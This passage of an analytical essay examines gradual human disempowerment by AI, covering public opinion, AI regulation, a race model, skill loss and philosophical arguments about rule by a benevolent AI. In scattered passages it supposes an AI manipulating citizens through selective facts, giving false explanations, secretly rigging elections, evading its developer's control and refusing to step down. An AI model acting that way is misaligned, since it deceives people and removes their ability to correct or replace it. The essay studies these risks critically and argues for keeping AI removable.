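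Voters do act when AI affects their neighbourhood. In a March poll reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The same article says that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this sort of mobilization and countermobilization. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) still found a majority against building more data centres.

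People notice a noisy data centre much more easily than a slow loss of collective control. Rutgers reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". People could easily go on objecting to AI making final decisions while employers, banks and courts adopted it step by step, each with a human supervisor who almost always approved the AI's decisions.

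### Statements, promises and laws

The most explicit public demand to prevent disempowerment has no legal force. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement listed "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" among its concerns. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

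By September 2026, leaders of companies that build the most advanced models were also asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump objected because China might gain an advantage. On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Auditors might catch a company that ignores its own rules, but they have no say in how much of its government a country automates.

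A few states have passed binding AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

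These laws deal with loss of control in a narrow sense. California's law covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A takeover would easily meet that definition, but gradual disempowerment might never meet it, because it could happen without any single incident hurting anyone.

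Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, which could give people more time to respond to the dangers. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a model that passed every safety evaluation could still replace a ministry's staff.

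Stricter AI rules already have broad public support in the United States. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same survey, 81% prioritized safety over staying at the forefront of AI and 14% chose the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Polls are less useful for answering Trump's objection about China.

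### Why two sides that want to slow down may race

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to slow AI development or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be for each country, with the American score first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like it best when both slow down. But if one expects the other to race, it does better by racing too, since 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate only if it is sure enough of the other. If *p* is the probability that China slows down, the United States should slow down when

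4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both want to slow down will therefore race if each thinks the other only 60% likely to slow.

Inspections would help even if they changed nobody's aims. If the United States could detect cheating early and start racing again, slowing alone might be worth 1.5 instead of 0. The country should then slow down whenever *p* is above one third.

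Trust and inspections would not be enough if winning were worth more. If racing against a rival that had slowed down scored 5 instead of 3, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, so they would need an agreement with penalties. A government that expects superintelligence to disempower its makers too will not value a lead very highly, but one that expects to control it may value the lead above anything a treaty could offer. Progress on alignment could therefore make an agreement harder to reach by making victory look safer.

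Jedlička uses railway gauges as an example of lock-in, in which an early choice becomes very hard to reverse. Railway gauges also show how people can solve an assurance game. Most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, so their trains could not run on northern track. A company that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The companies therefore agreed on a date, and over two days in 1886 workers moved one rail three inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track. Each company could see whether its neighbours had made the change, but it is much harder for an AI developer to see what a rival is training in a data centre.

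Gradual disempowerment also involves many more than two players. If twenty firms each independently have a 98% chance of keeping a promise not to automate, the chance that all of them keep it is only about two thirds.

### Taking control back

A country that lets AI run its tax offices keeps collective control if a later government can end the arrangement. That government would need officials who could assess taxes themselves, and records they could read. It would need courts and police that obeyed it even if the AI's owners objected, and enough money to get through a few years of worse service. Voters would also have to believe that human officials could do the job.

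The officials may be the hardest to keep. Staff who review an AI system's decisions get practice at judging them, but not at making decisions and carrying them out themselves. An office also has most reason to hand over its slowest and most expensive decisions, which often teach its staff the most. If the system performs well for fifteen years, paying people to stay ready looks like a waste, even though the need for them is growing. The institution may look unchanged. For example, a parliament could still vote on the budget each year after its last adviser able to write an alternative had retired.

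The American nuclear weapons programme lost knowledge in this way without AI being involved. Its factories made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, until the late 1980s. When engineers later needed more of it to refurbish old warheads, they found that their agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office described the problem in 2009. The engineers had old samples to study and eventually made Fogbank again, but only after a long delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

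A reserve of skilled people need not be large. If a tax service had 1,000 officials who could work without AI, lost 5% of them each year and trained no replacements, about 600 would remain after ten years and 360 after twenty. If running the service without AI took 400 officials, the service could no longer take back control after about eighteen years. Training twenty new officials a year would keep the number from falling below 400. The officials would also need regular practice on real cases, and every government for decades would have to keep paying for the training and practice.

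Control over AI development may be especially hard to recover, because the systems people would want to correct might be designing their own successors. Much of this work happens out of sight. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first. Apollo Research, where most of these researchers worked, warns that companies might use such systems before assessing them thoroughly and let them change code, run commands and direct other AI systems. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a map of the routes by which automated AI research could lead to a loss of control.

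Governments could see more of this work if companies had to report how much of it they had automated, as Apollo proposes. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but those summaries don't have to show how much of the research people still do. Governments would also have to define how to measure automation, since Anthropic and OpenAI now use different measures. Even with an agreed measure, officials who learned that a company had automated 90% of its research would still need to know whether its researchers could train and correct a model without AI or had forgotten how.

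## Whether rule by a benevolent AI would be a loss

Being able to take back control would matter much less if an AI governed so well that nobody wanted to. Suppose an aligned AI has governed the world for fifty years. Nobody is poor, the courts are fair, and people choose their own friends, work and religion. They elect town councils, but nobody can overrule the AI or dismiss it. If the state is only a provider of services, as Scott Alexander suggests, they have the best state in history. Many philosophers would say these people have still lost something, but disagree about what.

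### Whether self-rule gives better results

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An official who chooses a job for a widow will probably choose badly, because he does not know that she hates mornings or that she moved away to avoid her brother.

People may not always remain the best judges of their own interests. An AI that had read a woman's messages for thirty years might predict better than she could which of two jobs she would still enjoy in five years. But it could tell her and leave the choice to her. She would then get most of the benefit of its knowledge and keep her freedom, and would do worse only when she ignored good advice. In private life, therefore, a ruler that knows more than people do has a strong case for advising them but a much weaker one for deciding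 for them.

Mill also thought that judgement, like muscle, grows only with use. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a perfectly good despot "of superhuman mental activity" and expected the despot's subjects to become passive, since few people think hard about questions they will never decide. An AI that cared about people's minds could give them real problems and let them make mistakes, but on the largest questions it would have to choose between developing their judgement and getting the best result.

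Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, made an awkward exception to his own principles. He considered despotism legitimate over peoples who he believed could not yet improve through free discussion, as long as it improved them. A superintelligence might see all of humanity the same way.

Another reason for self-rule is that people cannot correct a ruler they cannot remove. A ruler that knows more than they do would make fewer factual mistakes and could correct most of them itself. But an AI with slightly wrong aims would not see them as mistaken, and greater knowledge would only help it pursue them. Even fixing good aims in place is risky. Sparrow (2023) points out in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that the machine's fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own.

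An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for an AI ruler depends on its aims staying good. Suppose that elected governments are bad in one year out of four, and that an AI ruler has a 95% chance of being good for ever and a 5% chance of being equally bad for ever. Over a thousand years, people can expect 250 bad years under elected governments and only 50 under the AI. But if a good AI also has a 0.1% chance each year of going permanently wrong, the expected number of bad years under the AI rises to about 400. People therefore have reason to keep rulers removable even if an AI knows more than they do, unless they are almost certain that its aims will stay good for centuries. This argument supports collective control rather than private freedom, because whether people can remove a government doesn't determine how much it interferes in their lives.

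### Authorship and the experience machine

If the AI stays good, any remaining loss must be one that good results cannot make up for. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives who, he said, need adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live out his days. Nobody gives the man orders, but he can decide only trivial things, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear.

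A benevolent AI need not limit people to trivial choices, like the man trapped in a pit in Joseph Raz's example. It could give most people more options than they have now, since few cleaners today can decide to become astronomers. Manipulation is the more serious danger. An AI that knew everyone well could get its way by choosing which true facts to mention, and people would think they had decided for themselves. Under Raz's account, it would be wrong for an AI to govern private life through such manipulation, but AI rule itself would not be ruled out.

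Raz's account gives less support to collective control, because people can shape their own lives without having a say in foreign policy. His theory of authority even favours the AI. He held that a government normally has authority over people if following its orders would help them act on the reasons that apply to them better than their own judgement would. A superintelligence might easily meet that standard on taxes or epidemics. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Someone who thinks a nation's way of life belongs in this exception can accept his theory and still object to AI rule.

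Robert Nozick tested whether good experiences are all that people want. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could make someone floating in a tank believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things and not just feel as if they were doing them. Some of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported a study in which students imagined finding out that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% said they would stay.

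People under a benevolent AI would have real friends and write real novels, so Nozick's experience machine is not much of an objection to their private lives, but it is more relevant to their politics. An AI could let candidates campaign freely while secretly steering events so that its preferred candidate always won. Voters would feel that they governed themselves, much like Vinge's "stay-behinds", who only seem to command godlike slaves. Anyone who thinks these voters lack something valuable values collective control for more than the feeling of having it.

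### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. In his view, a slave whose master lets him marry, travel and keep his earnings is still unfree, because the master could withdraw his permission at any time. The slave would count as free on the familiar view that freedom means not being stopped from doing what one wants. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without regard to the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A law that citizens can effectively challenge may therefore restrict them without dominating them.

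Sparrow applies this to Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that "if we're lucky" computers might decide to keep us as pets. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even if an AI asked people what they wanted and listened carefully, they would not be free, because a free people must be able to stop a government that fails to persuade them, and they could not stop a superintelligence. Sparrow borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", under which citizens are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People ruled by an AI would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs please their owners, in case it stopped treating them well.

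If Sparrow is right, the loss extends to private life as well as politics, because even a marriage would depend on the AI's continuing goodwill. In his view, the loss would remain even if the AI governed people well or left them alone. He concludes that researchers who expect superintelligence should reconsider whether to work on AI at all, and he calls the effort to make it friendly a distraction.

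In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that the same reasoning would apply to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him, so people who value freedom would have to hope that he did not exist. Luck thinks many of them would rather give up the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck prefers an AI that could act against them and would stop the attack, even though it dominates people. He suggests that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them when that is right. He adds that parents have this kind of power over children.

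The alien example shows that an irresistible power could sometimes be good. But people could accept a power to prevent massacres without accepting one over schools, taxes and marriages. The comparison with parents is even weaker, because children grow up and can leave home. Luck himself notes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

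Pettit's standard may also be impossible to meet. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that any group strong enough to protect everyone from domination could dominate them itself. A national army, for example, could seize power. One answer is that domination comes in degrees, and an army whose soldiers can refuse to join a coup dominates people less than an AI that needs nobody's help.

The example of the kindly master may get much of its force from the fact that real masters change their minds. We can exclude that possibility by comparing two worlds in which an AI governs equally well forever and each person's life goes the same way in both. In only one of them, people have a reliable off switch, which they never use. Pettit would say that only these people are free. Someone who thinks neither world is better should treat domination as a danger sign rather than a harm in itself.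 The sign would still be very important in practice, because nobody can be sure that a ruler will stay kind.

### Equality, and decisions nobody can follow

Some philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals, whatever laws it produces. Citizens disagree about how to live together, and giving each of them one vote is a public way of refusing to rank their judgement. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund suggested answering people who claim to know better by granting that they may be right and asking what makes them the boss.

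This defence of democracy is stronger against monarchy than against rule by AI. A king places one family above everyone else, but an AI that ruled everybody alike might leave people more equal to one another than they are today, when rich donors have more influence than other voters. People would lose the standing of having their opinions count in common decisions, but only in politics, since a decent democracy doesn't put anyone's private life to a vote.

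The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), built on Estlund's work to ask what is wrong with good decisions that the public cannot understand. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government, not a machine takeover, in which computer algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Secrecy and privacy are not his main concerns, since citizens might be unable to follow the reasoning even if a government published all its software.

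Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as a small example of dependence on software. Human storekeepers would keep books together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room. This wastes less space, but workers cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will gradually become dependent in a similar way as they adopt one useful system after another. He does not think it is enough to tell a taxpayer that software picks out likely tax evaders. If the state is going to use force against people, he argues, it should let them examine and dispute the factors that the software considers.

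Danaher accepts that algorithms may collect taxes better than officials do and perhaps treat minorities more fairly, so he sees a trade-off rather than a simple wrong. He finds none of the remedies he considers satisfactory. Human reviewers would need experts to explain the systems, so power would pass to the experts. Modest improvements to people's brains would not let them follow billions of data points. Recording officials would give citizens more data without improving their understanding. A personal AI adviser would be another algorithm that each citizen had to trust.

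People already defer to experts they cannot follow, such as central bankers, and a superintelligence might explain itself far better than they do. Danaher replies that this deference is a compromise people should escape if they can. A greater difficulty is that an AI could give each citizen a clear and convincing explanation that was not its real reason. Citizens would need to be able to check the explanation as well as understand it.

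In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) questions whether opacity is what makes rule by algorithms illegitimate. He argues that officials who govern in ways nobody can follow go on to violate the public's rights and their own obligations, and that these violations are what make their rule illegitimate. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so critics of algocracy need a different argument. They could blame the people who install the system, who do have obligations to the public. That works while a minister can still withdraw the system, but after a permanent handover no human official would have the power to put things right.

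### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Even people who did not miss politics might wonder what purpose their lives had. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that everything has gone well and human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs, but a culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport and conversation could replace much of what work gave them. In deep redundancy, effort outside work also loses its point. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their body overnight, or to study Greek if an AI could edit knowledge of it into their brain.

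Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks people could have intense pleasures and a greater capacity to appreciate beauty, and an AI could design challenges for them, which he calls artificial purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life involves producing something of value, which would be impossible if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates what is good. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or work out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

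Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by Scott Alexander, describes Bostrom's answers to people who are increasingly hard to satisfy. Someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest on foot, even though a machine could put them on the summit. Someone who wants to help others can climb it for a friend who has pledged to be sad if they don't, which Alexander finds a little gimmicky. Religious ritual may be a better answer, because a robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. Alexander adds that most people today also get by without making a unique contribution to the world.

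These answers are mostly about private life, and people could follow them under almost any ruler. Alexander notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics, though it could be another source of meaning. Alexander's example starts from Bostrom's brief suggestion of "utopia-free zones", where no machine will rescue a climber who falls. A climber dying in a crevasse might beg for help after all, so somebody has to decide whether the law should allow such zones. A superintelligence might give a wiser answer than any parliament, but people may value self-government, like fasting, partly because nobody else can do it for them. If so, handing government to an AI would end one of the few activities that still had a point in a solved world.

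### What people have now, and what they might keep

Each person would lose little influence under a permanent ruler, because most people have very little influence on collective decisions as it is. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. But together, the 131 million people who voted that year removed a party from the White House, and under a permanent ruler they would lose that power to change the government. The loss is therefore greater if people value belonging to a group that governs itself than if what matters is each person's own influence.

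Rule by a benevolent AI would also be much better for people who live under dictators. Bales points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from a loss of democratic control. A North Korean would gain a great deal of private freedom under a benevolent AI, and she has no vote to lose. The only collective control she would give up is the hope that her country might one day govern itself.

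A good ruler could also leave people to govern themselves within limits, as the AI in Alexander's "Kemalist" version would. Democracies already accept some limits. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans feel oppressed by this. However, it also allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. An AI that only prevented nuclear war and coups might take very little freedom from people in practice, but it would not let them replace its limits.

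Puerto Rico is an example of self-government within limits set by someone else. Its people have elected their own governor since 1948 and have had their own constitution since 1952, but they have no voting member of Congress. In 2016, during a debt crisis, Congress created a board that could overrule the island's budgets. Puerto Ricans had no vote that could stop it, whether or not it was a good idea. A people might govern themselves under an AI for centuries without any such intervention, and most would probably feel free. Pettit would say that they were still in Puerto Rico's position, because the AI could have overruled them and they could not have stopped it.

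### Consent across generations

People sometimes bind themselves for good reasons. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Humanity might similarly ask an AI to take charge because it did not trust itself with nuclear weapons. Williams describes such a handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, but suppose that 90% of the world's adults came to favour it after a long and honest debate.

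The other 10% would still not have consented, which is Teslo's objection on a smaller scale. Democracies often overrule minorities, but the losers can usually try again at the next election. Ulysses bound only himself, and only until his ship had passed the Sirens. Mill thought that even one person's consent had a limit, and that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good.

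The people who would live longest under the AI could not vote. If adults lived from 18 to 80 and every age were equally common, then after 31 years half of all adults would have been too young to vote, and after 62 years all of them would have been. Thomas Jefferson raised this concern in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that a majority of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Madison replied that the living also inherit benefits, that constant renewal would make government unstable, and that people who do not object to existing laws can be assumed to accept them.

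Madison's last point applies poorly to an AI that governs the whole world, because people born under its rule have nowhere else to go. David Hume had already criticized the idea of tacit consent in 1748, using the example of a man carried onto a ship while asleep. Hume thought it absurd to say that the man accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

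Supporters of a handover can answer that refusing it also binds later generations. If people keep their nuclear weapons and then use them, their grandchildren will not have agreed to that either. But if a handover is postponed, later generations can still choose it, unless a catastrophe happens first, whereas they could not reverse a permanent one.

A vote every twenty years would come close to meeting Jefferson's demand, provided that people knew how to govern without the AI, the AI did not raise each generation to vote for it, and it stepped down if it lost. If it refused to step down, later voters would be like Hume's passenger, who could say what he thought of the captain but could not leave the ship.
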